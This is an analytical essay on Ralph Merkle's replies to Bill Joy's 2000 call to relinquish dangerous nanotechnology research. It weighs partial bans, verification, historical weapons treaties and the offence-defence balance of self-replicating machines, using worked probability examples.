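# Ralph Merkle's Response to Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us"

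## What Joy proposed and why Merkle answered

In April 2000 the magazine *Wired* published Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long essay against continuing some kinds of research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer and software company. Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer who had moved into nanotechnology research, answered him at a Stanford University symposium on April 1, 2000, and in several publications between then and 2004. Merkle agreed that nanotechnology could do great harm, but he objected to banning the research because he thought a ban would leave the technology to whoever ignored it. Both men were discussing a machine that did not yet exist but that they expected someone to build within a few decades.

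### Assemblers and gray goo

In the dispute with Joy, "nanotechnology" meant molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of products by placing atoms or molecules exactly. The word has since spread to much of ordinary chemistry and materials science, and Merkle remarked in *Why you should care about molecular nanotechnology* that people were using it for stain-resistant pants and sun tan lotion. K. Eric Drexler, the field's best-known theorist, set out the idea for a general audience in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. His scheme centred on the assembler, a molecular machine that would build structures by positioning molecules under programmed control.

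A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, and a single arm that placed a million of them every second would need roughly 1.6 billion years to place them all. A useful factory therefore needs an enormous number of arms, and one cheap way to get them is to have the arms build one another. If a machine makes one copy of itself an hour, and every copy does the same, there are 2²⁴ machines after a day, or almost 17 million. A machine or set of machines that can make copies of itself is called a self-replicating system. Merkle (2000), in *Nanotechnology is coming*, attributed the low cost of future products to this ability.

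The same doubling frightened people. Drexler warned in 1986 that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones, spread on the wind and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Nanotechnologists came to use the name "gray goo" for this scenario, in which self-replicating machines consume the natural environment to make copies of themselves. Not every self-replicating system could do this. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) borrow a list of requirements from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a policy group. The machine would have to move about, protect itself with a shell, and carry a full set of its own plans with computers to read them. It would also have to break down whatever chemicals it met into simple feedstock and build new machines from it. All of this equipment would have to fit in one very small body.

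Joy quoted at length Drexler's warning that such replicators could easily be impossible to stop, "at least if we make no preparation", and so did Freitas and Merkle. Much of the disagreement is about that condition. Merkle thought that preparation was possible and that research was the way to prepare. Joy went back to *Engines of Creation* after more than ten years and found some of Drexler's proposed safeguards naive.

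### How Joy reached relinquishment

Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book about humans merging with intelligent machines. Joy had admired Drexler's book on nanotechnology in the 1980s, and in 1989 he told a nanotechnology conference that scientists could not ignore the ethics of their work. Physicists then persuaded him that the technology might not work, or not soon, and he turned to writing software. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as circuit elements, had become practical. Joy now thought the breakthrough to assemblers "quite likely within the next 20 years".

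That forecast has not come true. Merkle still describes self-replicating molecular manufacturing as theoretical on his home page, which mentions events of 2022. The delay weakens Joy's case for urgency, but most of his argument is about what would happen once such machines existed.

"Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" starts from self-replication, which Joy considered the common danger in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR, as he called them). A bomb goes off once, but an engineered organism or a replicating robot can become many. Joy had worked on computer networks for much of his career and had seen runaway copying first-hand. On a network it could at worst bring down machines or a service, whereas in the new fields the copies would be loose in the physical world.

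Joy argued that with GNR, individuals and small groups could cause accidents or commit abuses on a scale once reserved for states, because these technologies would need neither large plants nor rare materials. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Building a nuclear weapon had required, at least for a time, rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons had tended to need large programmes. He added that destructive uses of nanotechnology were far easier to create than constructive ones, and that an attacker need not be suicidal, since a device could be built to affect only one region or one genetically distinct group of people. He also noted that companies seeking large profits were doing most of the work on GNR, whereas governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories.

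Joy considered and rejected the idea of building shields against these technologies. He compared such shields with the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for a defence against Soviet missiles, which the writer Arthur C. Clarke had dismissed as nonsense in its most ambitious form. Drexler had proposed an active nanotechnological shield, a sort of immune system for the biosphere that would defend against dangerous replicators. Joy replied that nothing could prevent such a shield from developing autoimmune problems and attacking the biosphere itself. He expected similar problems with shields against engineered organisms and robots. These shields would not be ready in time, he argued, and developing them would be at least as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. He also considered moving into space, but asked what would happen to the people left behind and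 whether the danger would follow those who left.

With those options gone, Joy wrote, the only realistic alternative was relinquishment. He meant that people should stop developing any technology they judged too dangerous, which would require not pursuing some kinds of knowledge.

Joy argued for relinquishment by elimination, so his argument can be no stronger than his case against the alternatives, and he dismissed defence rather quickly. His case against Drexler's shield rests on a comparison with autoimmune disease, which shows that a shield could go wrong, but not that it would, or that the harm would match that of an attack nobody could resist. Joy also called relinquishment the only "realistic" alternative. Since he held defence to a demanding standard of feasibility, he had to show that relinquishment could meet one too.

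### What relinquishment would have required

Joy cited history as evidence that relinquishment could work. The United States had unilaterally and without preconditions given up developing biological weapons, and treaties against biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) had followed. Joy's account of the American decision resembles his argument about GNR. He wrote that the weapons would take enormous effort to create, but rogue states or terrorists could then easily copy them, so the country was safer without them. He also acknowledged that plans to put atomic energy under international control after 1945 had failed and that an arms race had followed.

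Joy thought verification would be difficult but not impossible. He wanted a regime like the one for biological weapons "but on an unprecedented scale", with checks in cyberspace as well as at physical sites. Companies would have to open up work they considered proprietary, presumably in return for new forms of intellectual property protection. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom of action. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle on violations, even at great personal sacrifice.

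Joy wrote that verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to distinguish from legitimate work. He also wrote that GNR technologies do not divide clearly into commercial and military uses, which puts them among the hardest cases for the kind of inspection he was counting on.

Joy's essay does not list the research to be given up, provide a test for deciding when a technology is too dangerous, or name a body to make the decision. In *Killjoy*, an interview from shortly after the Stanford symposium, Salon asked him whether scientists or an international body should be in control. Joy did not say who should be, but gave seven reasons why the new technologies would be harder to regulate than nuclear ones, including their speed of development and the impossibility of recalling something once released. He said something had to be restricted, whether people's actions, the information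 or the tools. He raised the idea of unpublished patents, but immediately added that this might make matters worse.

Joy also gave a milder version of the proposal in the interview. He told Salon that commercial companies did not worry him. Many firms with disastrous technology in their laboratories would be difficult to manage but "not inconceivable", but he could not accept every individual having the same power. Restricting dangerous tools to supervised laboratories is very different from ending the research, and some objections to ending the research do not apply to restricting the tools. Merkle took Joy to mean ending the research, which is a fair reading of the essay.

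### Merkle and his replies

As a student in the 1970s, Merkle co-invented public key cryptography, which lets two people who have never shared a secret exchange messages that an eavesdropper cannot read. According to his biography on the website of the radio programme Coast to Coast AM, he worked from 1988 to 1999 at Xerox PARC, a research centre in California, on computational nanotechnology, the study of molecular machines by calculation. He then became a Principal Fellow at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company in Texas. He had been publishing on self-replicating manufacturing since 1990, long before Joy wrote his essay.

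He was also close to the Foresight Institute, the non-profit that Drexler had started in the late 1980s to prepare society for nanotechnology. Merkle chaired two of its conferences and won the 1998 Feynman Prize for his theoretical work. The institute's announcement of the Stanford symposium, which the computing pioneer Doug Engelbart forwarded to colleagues (Engelbart (2000), in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*), called him "Foresight's own Ralph Merkle". He later helped to draft the Foresight Guidelines, the institute's rules for developing nanotechnology safely. Joy also knew this circle. He raised the ethics of nanotechnology at Foresight's first conference in 1989, and the programme of Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Foresight/IMM Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) lists him on the same page as Drexler and Merkle.

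Merkle's reply is spread over five texts:

- **April 1, 2000.** Prepared comments for the Stanford symposium "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?", which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised and at which Joy also spoke. Freitas (2006) lists them as a response to the *Wired* essay.
- **June 27, 2000.** "Nanotechnology: Designs for the Future", an interview in *Ubiquity*, a magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM* is a short excerpt containing his case against relinquishment.
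- **September 11, 2000.** An article in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, the German translation of *Nanotechnology is coming*.
- **January 2001.** An opinion piece for engineers, IEEE Spectrum's *Nanotechnology* (2001), which names Joy and rejects his proposal.
- **2004.** *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, written with the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas. One section takes up the objection that assemblers are too dangerous to design.

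Merkle's employer, Zyvex, was developing the technology that Joy wanted stopped. In IEEE Spectrum, Merkle wrote that the company was working on positional assembly at scales down to the molecular, and described its project for micron-sized robotic arms that would assemble more robotic arms from ready-made parts. Zyvex Labs' *Ubiquity Magazine (June 27, 2000)* presents the ACM interview as an interview with the company. Merkle was open about the connection, but it is a reason to look for outside support for his assurances about safety. It has less bearing on his reasoning about bans, which someone with no stake in the matter could have presented in the same words.

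Merkle's answer was about nanotechnology. Although the Stanford symposium was about intelligent robots, The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, written by an attendee a few days later, gives the impression that Merkle was concerned about commercial development rather than machine sentience. In IEEE Spectrum, he described Joy's proposal as relinquishing nanotechnology research and development. That description leaves out two of Joy's three fields. It also extends the proposal to all of nanotechnology, although Joy had spoken of technologies that are too dangerous and had never said how much of nanotechnology he meant. In the 2004 discussion of whether assemblers are too dangerous, biotechnology and artificial intelligence come up only in a quotation from the writer Glenn Reynolds, who thought that controls on any of these fields would drive research underground.

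Some of Merkle's argument would still apply to the other two fields. In the *Ubiquity* interview he spoke of blocking "new technology" in general, and if a ban that some people evade is useless against assemblers, it may be useless against engineered viruses for the same reason. His reassurance about accidents does not carry over, because it depends on a contrast between manufactured replicators, which need not be able to survive outdoors, and living things, which are "wonderfully adaptable" and can. Joy's chief worry about genetic engineering was that someone would create a plague, by accident or on purpose, and the germ that caused it would be a living thing. Safeguards against gray goo also do not address Joy's fear that intelligent robots would displace human beings, since robots could do that without consuming the biosphere.

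## Why Merkle thought a partial ban worse than none

Merkle gave *Ubiquity* his case against relinquishment in a few sentences, which the Foresight Institute reprinted on its website. The argument runs as follows:

1. If people agree to back away from a technology, some developers will ignore the agreement.
2. The developers who keep to it will be the most responsible ones.
3. The others will build the technology anyway.
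4. The agreement therefore changes who builds the technology and does nothing to prevent it.

Merkle concluded that relinquishment, "unless it is absolutely 100 percent effective, is not effective at all". If 99.99 percent of people complied, he argued, the 0.01 percent who ignored the ban would be the ones to develop the technology. Glenn Reynolds, a law professor on Foresight's board, later made a similar argument in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003). He wrote that a ban that stopped 99.999 percent of the research but missed a few projects in rogue states would make matters worse, because those states would then have a monopoly.

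Somebody would almost certainly ignore a ban, but it is much less clear that they would succeed. Reynolds recounted that Drexler had once tried relinquishment privately, keeping quiet about nanotechnology because he feared where it might lead. Drexler gave this up when he realised that other people could have the same idea, and he later discovered that the physicist Richard Feynman had anticipated the basic principles decades earlier. His experience shows that one person's silence cannot keep an idea secret, but it is little evidence of how easily a defector could build an assembler, since Feynman had the idea in 1959 and nobody built one as a result.

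In 2004 Freitas and Merkle restated the argument, saying that attempts to block the research will fail and will mainly slow down responsible groups that are developing defences. In the *Ubiquity* version, a ban hands the technology to worse people. The 2004 version adds that a ban leaves everyone else unprotected when those people use it. Freitas and Merkle also argued that a ban would forfeit economic, environmental and medical benefits.

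They conceded that a completely effective ban "might theoretically be effective" at avoiding the harm, but "blocking all groups for all time does not appear to be a feasible goal". By that standard, a ban that held for fifty years and then collapsed would fail, though it might still have been worth having. Their own recommendations do not meet the standard either. They wanted to hinder development by "less responsible groups" and to outlaw the most dangerous designs, while admitting that some criminals and governments always evade such laws. They must therefore have thought that an imperfect restriction can be useful, at least when responsible groups remain free to work on defences.

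### What a leak would cost

The 99.99 percent figure leaves out how much the laboratories that defy a ban could do alone. Suppose, in an example that is neither Merkle's nor Joy's, that 10,000 laboratories are working on assemblers and would succeed in 20 years if nobody interfered. Governments ban the work and one laboratory defies them, so compliance is 99.99 percent. If any one laboratory could have finished alone in about 20 years, the ban gains almost no time and Merkle's conclusion follows. If progress depends on total effort, however, the defiant laboratory would have to do the work of all 10,000, which would take it 200,000 years.

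Real research falls somewhere between these cases. Laboratories duplicate one another's work, so cutting the effort ten-thousandfold might slow progress only tenfold, but that would still turn 20 years into 200. But the laboratory that defied the ban might be a national programme with a quarter of the world's effort. It would then need 80 years even if progress were proportional to total effort, and less if its government expanded it. It could also use the computers and microscopes that everyone else kept improving for other purposes.

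Reynolds pointed out that the main tools of nanotechnology research were computers and scanning probe microscopes, which were inexpensive and which laboratories often built themselves. A secret project would therefore be easy to start and hide, but not necessarily easy to finish. More than twenty years of research without a ban have not produced an assembler, which suggests that a lone laboratory would not have built one quickly.

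Joy's own account supports both sides. If assemblers are like biological weapons, which he considered hard to create but easy to copy, a ban is most likely to work before anyone has built an assembler. The case for a ban is much weaker afterwards because, as Joy (2000) said of ideas in these fields, "Once they are out, they are out." Merkle has since expressed a worry very close to Joy's, telling CoinDesk (2016) that technology was letting "smaller and smaller groups" do more and more damage. If the number of people needed to develop a dangerous technology also keeps falling, a ban that would have caused a long delay in 2000 might cause a short one later.

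Merkle's assumption about responsible developers also needs qualifying, because they can have accidents, which a ban would prevent if they obeyed it. Suppose that each of the 10,000 laboratories in the example has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster in any year. Together they have about a 9.5 percent chance a year. If the one laboratory that defies the ban is a thousand times as dangerous as each of the others, its chance is 1 percent. Merkle could reply that this calculation leaves out the defences the other 9,999 laboratories would have been building. It still shows that a restriction with a few violators can greatly reduce the danger when the danger grows with the number of people who have the technology.

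### How likely a ban must be to hold

The share of developers who comply with a ban is different from the chance that the ban holds completely. A second invented example deals with that chance. Let *q* be the probability that a ban holds completely, *a* the probability of catastrophe without a ban, and *b* the probability of catastrophe if there is a ban and it leaks. Assume that no catastrophe happens when the ban holds. The risk with a ban is then (1 − *q*)*b*, and the ban lowers the risk when

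(1 − *q*)*b* < *a*, which means *q* > 1 − *a*/*b*.

With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.5, a leaking ban is two and a half times as dangerous as no ban, as Merkle feared. Even so, *q* only has to exceed 0.6 for the ban to reduce the risk. At *q* = 0.8, the ban halves the risk from 0.2 to 0.1. The required *q* approaches 1 only if a leaking ban is enormously more dangerous than no ban.

The two premises of 2004 fit this formula. If attempts to block the research are sure to fail, *q* is zero. If they also weaken defences enough, *b* is larger than *a*, and the ban increases the risk. The argument is valid, but it depends on bans being sure to fail, which is a judgment about politics and policing, and on the missing defences mattering more than the delay. If a lone defector would need centuries, *b* could easily be smaller than *a*, and even a ban certain to leak would reduce the risk.

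Merkle's figure supports his argument better if laboratories decide separately whether to comply. Suppose each of the 10,000 laboratories independently has a 99.99 percent chance of obeying. The chance that all of them obey is 0.9999 raised to the power 10,000, or about 0.37, well short of the 0.6 needed. With the same *a* and *b*, the ban raises the risk of catastrophe from 0.2 to about 0.32. Each laboratory would have to be about 99.995 percent reliable for the ban to reduce the risk. Laboratories do not decide independently, however, since they share funders, inspectors and governments, and a government that enforces the ban well makes all of its laboratories more likely to comply. Joy's proposal therefore depended heavily on verification.

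A ban is also less likely to hold the longer it has to last. With a 2 percent chance of failing each year, it has about a 60 percent chance of lasting 25 years. The formula includes only catastrophes, so anyone who values the medicines a ban would prevent will want a bigger reduction in risk than one just above the threshold.

### Two bans from history

Joy had called the American decision to give up biological weapons a "shining example of relinquishment". Eight days after Merkle's *Ubiquity* interview, Reynolds and Kopel (2000) used the same history against Joy in *Wait a Nano-Second…*. Drawing on Ed Regis's book *The Biology of Doom*, they wrote that the American and Soviet programmes had both been low priorities before the two countries agreed to a ban. The Soviet Union then created a new organisation, Biopreparat, enlarged its stocks of anthrax and other agents, and bred smallpox for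 use as a weapon. Reynolds and Kopel argued that it did so because the Americans were likely to obey the treaty, which gave a cheater a decisive advantage.

This is the best historical support for Merkle's argument, and it adds a point missing from his version, that a ban can make defection more rewarding. But Reynolds and Kopel also noted that nobody used the weapons, and they followed Regis in crediting political and cultural restraints. So a superpower violated the ban on a very large scale, and the catastrophe did not follow. We cannot judge from one case how dangerous violations are in general, and certainly not how dangerous they would be with a machine that copies itself.

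The ban also left the United States with some means of defence. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, observed that the country's strong biomedical research later enabled it to respond to biological attack. The treaty had outlawed weapons but not medical research. Hughes, who opposed relinquishment, warned that a complete ban on work with dangerous germs would have held back vaccines and antibiotics too. The loss of defences that worried Freitas and Merkle therefore depends on how much research a ban covers. Joy wanted to limit the pursuit of knowledge itself, so the objection applies more strongly to his proposal than to a ban on weapons.

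Freitas and Merkle took their historical example from Reynolds, citing his article of June 8, 2000, "Techno Worries Miss the Target". Reynolds wrote that Britain, then the world's only superpower, was so worried about high explosives in 1875 that it barred all private experiments in explosives and rocketry. As a result, he said, German missiles bombarded London "rather than the other way around".

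The *Explosives Act 1875* was less sweeping than that. It regulated the manufacture, keeping, sale, carriage and import of explosives. According to *Explosives Acts*, a reminiscence by someone who worked in explosives licensing, Parliament passed it in some haste after a barge carrying five tons of gunpowder blew up on the Regent's Canal in London in 1874. The Irish Statute Book's text of the Act includes a section on makers of new explosives "for experiment", which let a licensed factory make a new explosive similar to its licensed one on a small scale for trial, provided that it notified the Secretary of State. Another section let the government prohibit especially dangerous explosives or allow them only under licence.

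The Act did hinder amateurs. The British Interplanetary Society had hoped to experiment with rockets and found in 1936 that the Act prevented private tests of liquid-fuel ones. But Gatland (1945), in *Rocket Propulsion*, reported that a separate society in Manchester, founded in 1936, carried out numerous experiments with powder rockets. Britain as a whole still had rockets. Winter, Sims and Becklake (2014), in *Space Chronicle*, refer to the "ubiquitous" British cordite rocket of the Second World War.

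Reynolds's causal claim is therefore doubtful. The V-2 missiles that hit London came from a huge German military programme, and a law on private experiments did not stop the British government from starting its own. The missile is also a poor example of a decisive advantage for the side that did not hold back. According to *Operation Backfire* in the *London Review of Books*, a nuclear warhead would have justified the V-2's expense, but the V-2 did not have one. The example is still a modest argument against one country restricting itself while its rivals carry on. But Germany was never subject to the Act, so the case is not evidence of what happens when some people evade an international, inspected ban, the kind Joy wanted.

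### What Joy could say in reply

The biological weapons treaty was a poor model for the inspections Joy wanted. Hughes pointed out that it had no mechanism for investigation or enforcement, and that both Washington and Moscow had refused to let international agencies inspect their biodefence laboratories freely. In his view, the only progress, "and that slight", had come from bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitor the peaceful use of a technology while looking for weapons work. That record is a reason to supervise nanotechnology rather than stop it.

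Reynolds also argued that it would be hard to define what inspectors should look for. A ban on building assemblers would still allow much research that a developer could readily turn into assemblers. A wider ban would cover precise chip-making and much of biotechnology, with officials approving projects in advance. Reynolds expected telltale equipment to appear as the research advanced, but thought a ban would have lost its credibility by then. He may have dismissed inspection too quickly, because inspectors could still catch a project after it becomes visible if the last stage of the work takes long enough.

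Joy has a stronger case on delay. In *An Interview with Bill Joy* (2000), he told Walker that technology was changing about a thousand times faster than culture, and that society's ways of reaching collective decisions could not keep up. He thought some of the recklessness might go if people could agree that they did not need to rush. Hughes likewise thought that codes of ethics and strict export limits could give governments "crucial time" to agree on rules. A partial ban can provide this delay even though it fails Merkle's test.

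Reynolds argued that limits on research could lengthen the period of vulnerability. In a passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Dangers of Nanotech "Relinquishment"*, he suggested that dangerous uses may have the advantage early on and that the world becomes safer as the technology matures. This is a good objection to a ban that takes effect after the first dangerous machines exist, or one that slows defenders more than attackers. But a ban that delays the technology's whole development by thirty years does not lengthen the dangerous period, and it gives people thirty more years to prepare.

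Joy also turned to corporate liability. He had told Salon that companies did not worry him, but he told Walker that he feared a normal business venture with a disastrous, unforeseen outcome more than a "James Bond megalomaniac". By 2001 he was proposing that companies "monetize" such risks by including them in their accounts. Asked in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (Reiss, 2003) why markets kept putting money into the fields he feared, he answered, "Because they don't have to pay the bill."

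Merkle's argument hardly applies to this proposal, because liability does not make responsible firms leave the field and gives them a reason to be careful. Freitas and Merkle cited the cost of product liability lawsuits as one reason companies try to sell reliable products. But a company can lose no more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter it from risking an accident that might destroy everything, and it does nothing to deter a secret laboratory.

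### How Joy's position moved

Joy's account of what he wanted varied. According to Castillo's *Chief Sun Scientist Worries About Technology's Effects*, in a speech at Harvard in May 2000 he stopped short of proposing a body to govern technology, but said the country might have to amend its Constitution to distinguish speech from weapons made of computer code. That October, Dixon (2000) described him in *Manifest Technology* as calling for public discussion and raising the possibility of *voluntary* relinquishment.

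Later that month Joy spoke at the Pop!Tech conference, and a *Wired News* story made it appear that he had withdrawn his proposal. The Foresight Institute summarised the story under the headline "Bill Joy advocates common sense, not banning research". According to the story, some people had misinterpreted Joy as calling for a ban on some types of research, when he was only calling for a return to common sense. That is the reporter's wording, and the sentence quoted from Joy is about using reason to manage the tools that reason had created and does not mention bans. If Joy did complain of being misread, he was hardly being fair to his readers, since his essay had proposed limiting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

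He also kept calling for a scientists' oath. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Do no harm,' scientists are told* reported that a London group had already written one.

Joy's apparent retreat did not last. In February 2001 he suggested at a public forum in San Francisco that perhaps science should stop manipulating genes, even if gene therapy might save a child from incurable cancer. Richard Scheinin reported this in a *Mercury News* article, which Billings (2001) copied to a mailing list in *Re: Bill Joy again*. Joy said he could imagine "letting someone suffer to protect the group". He had evidently considered the lost benefits that Freitas and Merkle would later cite against a ban, and was prepared to give them up. He also proposed limits on free speech to stop dangerous technical knowledge from spreading. Reynolds wrote in a footnote that Joy had qualified his call in October 2000 but,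 from later accounts, seemed to be making it after all.

Freitas and Merkle cited a December 2003 interview in which, they wrote, Joy had "finally admitted" the need to "give the good guys a head start". The Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy today* called this the bottom line of his updated views, and its editor approved. The remark does sound like Merkle, but Joy was answering a question about whether he had become more or less worried, and moments later he told Reiss, "I stand by everything I wrote." He also asked, "What are we in such a hurry for?" Joy did not say whether he wanted to give the good guys a head start by speeding them up, as Merkle did, or by keeping the technology away from everyone else.

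In the 2003 interview, Joy did change his position on who should impose the restrictions. He said that he was not asking the government to do it and that centralised strategies do not work. Scientists would have to police themselves, with international organisations promoting ethical behaviour. This approach is in one respect more vulnerable to Merkle's argument than the inspections Joy had proposed in 2000, because a code of conduct binds only people who care about following it. Joy himself expected scientists to accept such limits only after a catastrophe.

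Kurzweil's account of Joy changed too. In a debate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2000, Kurzweil said that preventing the apocalypse Joy feared would essentially mean stopping all technological development. He later said that he and Joy both rejected relinquishing whole fields. This is Kurzweil's report of Joy's opinion, and it is hard to reconcile with what Joy had said about genes in San Francisco.

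## Whether nanotechnology favours attack or defence

Merkle's case against a ban assumes that responsible laboratories would build useful defences if nobody stopped them. But according to one attendee of the Stanford symposium on April 1, 2000, Merkle said the first question was whether nanotechnology helps attackers or defenders more (the offence-defence balance), and that answering it would take research. Joy asked him the same question about biological weapons, and Merkle said he was not sure.

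Joy's comparison with biological weapons was a good one. Governments had studied these weapons for decades, and if Merkle could not say whether they favoured attack or defence, research might not answer the same question about machines that nobody had built. But Merkle was not a specialist in biological weapons, and there may be no single answer. A vaccine can give defenders a large advantage against one germ but doesn't help against a germ altered to resist it. The balance in nanotechnology might also depend on the weapon and on who has prepared for it.

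### The afternoon at Stanford

Douglas Hofstadter had organised the symposium around two 1999 books in which Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that computers would overtake human beings. The announcement that Engelbart forwarded lists Joy as one of four main speakers and Merkle as one of four panel members. The attendee who described the event for The Integrity Papers estimated the crowd at 700 to 800 and remembered Joy and Merkle sitting side by side for most of the day.

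The attendee who described the exchange about biological weapons also recalled a show of hands. About half the hall thought nanotechnology favoured offence, about a third thought it favoured defence, and over two thirds agreed with Merkle that the question needed more study. People could vote for more study whichever side they had picked. If the fractions are right and nobody voted for both sides, five sixths of the hall took a side, so at least half took a side and also wanted more study. Some may have wanted it because they suspected that attackers would have the advantage.

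The vote is poor evidence about nanotechnology. Christine Peterson, the Foresight Institute's executive director, had sent the announcement to the institute's friends and advised them to arrive early, so Merkle's sympathisers may have filled many of the seats. Jeff Davis, another attendee, wrote that the audience forgot Joy's "gloom-and-doom message" the instant he finished speaking and preferred the cheerful talks. If the audience did lean towards Merkle, it is striking that half of them expected attackers to gain more. But even experts would have been guessing, because there were no actual weapons or defences to compare. In November 2000, *Is Nanotechnology Dangerous?* (Service, 2000) quoted the Stanford biophysicist Steven Block as saying, "Nobody has a clue how to build a nanoassembler."

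People who were there disagreed about whether Merkle had dealt with Joy's points. In the account above, Merkle raised the question of attack and defence and admitted that he did not know the answer for biological weapons. According to The Integrity Papers, however, Joy asked, "Is nanotechnology mainly offensive or defensive?", and Merkle "fudged" his reply. The same writer remembered that the two men tussled several times and neither conceded anything. Another attendee wrote to a mailing list that the atmosphere was not contentious at all. That attendee thought Merkle was right, but complained that he had made wisecracks and had not even tried to address Joy's argument.

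These accounts are personal recollections by writers with strong opinions about the speakers. One listener may hear "I'm not sure" as candour and another as evasion, so the accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Merkle's prepared comments do not settle the point, because he wrote them before Joy questioned him. The best source is the recording, which the programming magazine Dr Dobb's put online and the Foresight Institute announced in *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online*.

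### Merkle's case for defence

Merkle gave a fuller answer in IEEE Spectrum in January 2001. He divided the dangers of nanotechnology into accidents and deliberate abuse, and argued that measures based on a clear understanding of the technology were the best protection against abuse. Distributed surveillance systems could quickly detect arms build-ups and the deployment of offensive weapons. Lighter and stronger materials, controlled by molecular computers, would allow "radically improved versions of existing weapons" to respond. Replicating factories could then produce the necessary defences quickly and in huge quantities. All of this depended on vigorous research to reveal both the threats and the countermeasures.

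The proposal takes up one paragraph and contains no estimates of speed, cost or numbers. An aggressor with the same technology would also have the replicating factories, better materials and molecular computers that the proposal lists. Merkle showed that nanotechnology could make defenders much stronger than they are today, but the offence-defence balance also depends on how much stronger it makes attackers.

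How soon the defenders notice an attack matters a great deal when both sides can replicate their weapons. Suppose, in an invented example, that an attacker releases one machine, that the number of machines doubles every hour, and that the defenders notice after 24 hours, when there are about 17 million. If the defenders' machines also double every hour and each can stop one attacking machine, the defenders can match the attack only if they already have about 17 million machines in store. If they notice after 48 hours, they need about 280 trillion.

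If each machine weighs a trillionth of a gram, 280 trillion of them weigh only 280 grams, which would be a small precaution for anyone with the technology. But if the attacker had released a gram of machines instead of a single one, the defenders would need 280 million tonnes.

Faster manufacturing is a poor substitute for a stockpile. If defenders started with one machine 24 hours after the attack began, and doubled their number every 50 minutes while the attackers doubled theirs every hour, they would need five days to catch up. By then the attacking machines would, in theory, weigh more than 3,000 times as much as the Earth. Real replicators would run out of material and energy long before that, but by then it would also be too late for the defenders. Merkle's third measure, rapid manufacture, is therefore useful against replicators mainly if it happens before the attack.

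In 2004, Freitas and Merkle put more weight on preparation. Following Freitas's work of 2000, they recommended more monitoring to detect abuse early and defences placed in advance. This is a better plan than the one in IEEE Spectrum, but it works only if somebody builds the defences before an attacker builds the weapon. The Foresight Institute understood the need for speed, and filed its notice of the Spectrum article, *Merkle in Spectrum*, under the joke heading "from the white-hats-must-move-fast dept." The Spectrum article gives no reason to expect that defenders will be ready first. They may have more money and scientists, but they have to prepare for many possible attacks, while an attacker needs to finish only one.

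### Research that helps attackers

Merkle's research programme would also produce knowledge that attackers could use. His list of defensive measures includes improved weapons, and a government can start an attack with weapons designed to respond to one. In Wired (2000), Joy quoted Arthur C. Clarke's guess that a total defence against missiles might be possible in a century or so. Clarke expected the technology to produce, as a by-product, weapons so terrible that nobody would bother with missiles.

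The report of Joy's San Francisco forum that Billings reposted describes two examples from biology. Russian scientists combined anthrax with a soil bacterium and produced a form that resisted vaccines. Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for laboratory mice accidentally created a disease that killed the mice. The Australian case is harder for Merkle, because the researchers were responsible people with a harmless purpose and still discovered something that an attacker might want to know.

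Computer viruses show how the same knowledge can reach both attackers and defenders. Freitas and Merkle retell a report by the journalist Clive Thompson, who met an Austrian programmer whose website offered a free program for generating malicious software. Thompson typed in a name, clicked yes a few times and had a working program that would wipe a hard drive. But he found that some virus writers send each new virus to antivirus companies straight away, so that the companies can update their software to recognise it. This works because a company can update its customers' computers quickly and because most virus attacks do limited damage. Defenders against a physical replicator would need to distribute machines as well as information, and might not be able to try again if their first defence failed.

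Some research probably does help defenders more than attackers, and work on detecting replicators is an obvious candidate. Freitas, in a passage from 2000 that the 2004 book reprints, called software simulations of replicators "essential preparatory work". Simulations can test a defence without anyone building a replicator, though an attacker could still learn from them which designs work. A programme that began with detectors and simulations would be much easier to defend against Joy's objections than vigorous research in general. Merkle did not make this distinction in IEEE Spectrum. He was only slightly less vague about the research he wanted than Joy, who had never listed what he wanted stopped.

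How much research it takes to answer Merkle's opening question also matters. If calculation can show which side nanotechnology favours, finding out is fairly safe. If someone has to build assemblers to find out, the danger will already exist by then, and if attackers turn out to have the advantage, we would learn it too late for the knowledge to be of much use. Joy complained to Service about waiting for proof, and asked whether it would take a gray goo accident to make people act. He was answering chemists who thought replicating machines impossible, but the question applies to Merkle's position too.

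### The price of surveillance

Merkle's surveillance systems were meant to detect arms build-ups and weapons deployments, which armies carry out, but Joy was more worried about individuals and small groups. A replicating weapon might require no build-up before its release, because it would multiply during the attack itself. To catch a small group before an attack, a surveillance system would have to watch ordinary laboratories and workshops, and perhaps homes.

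It would also raise many false alarms. If ten of a million workshops were making weapons, a system that correctly identified 99 percent of both the guilty and the innocent would probably catch all ten, but it would also flag about 10,000 innocent workshops. The authorities would have to inspect about a thousand innocent workshops for every one they found making weapons. Inspectors would see trade secrets and details of people's private lives, and a government could use the system against its opponents.

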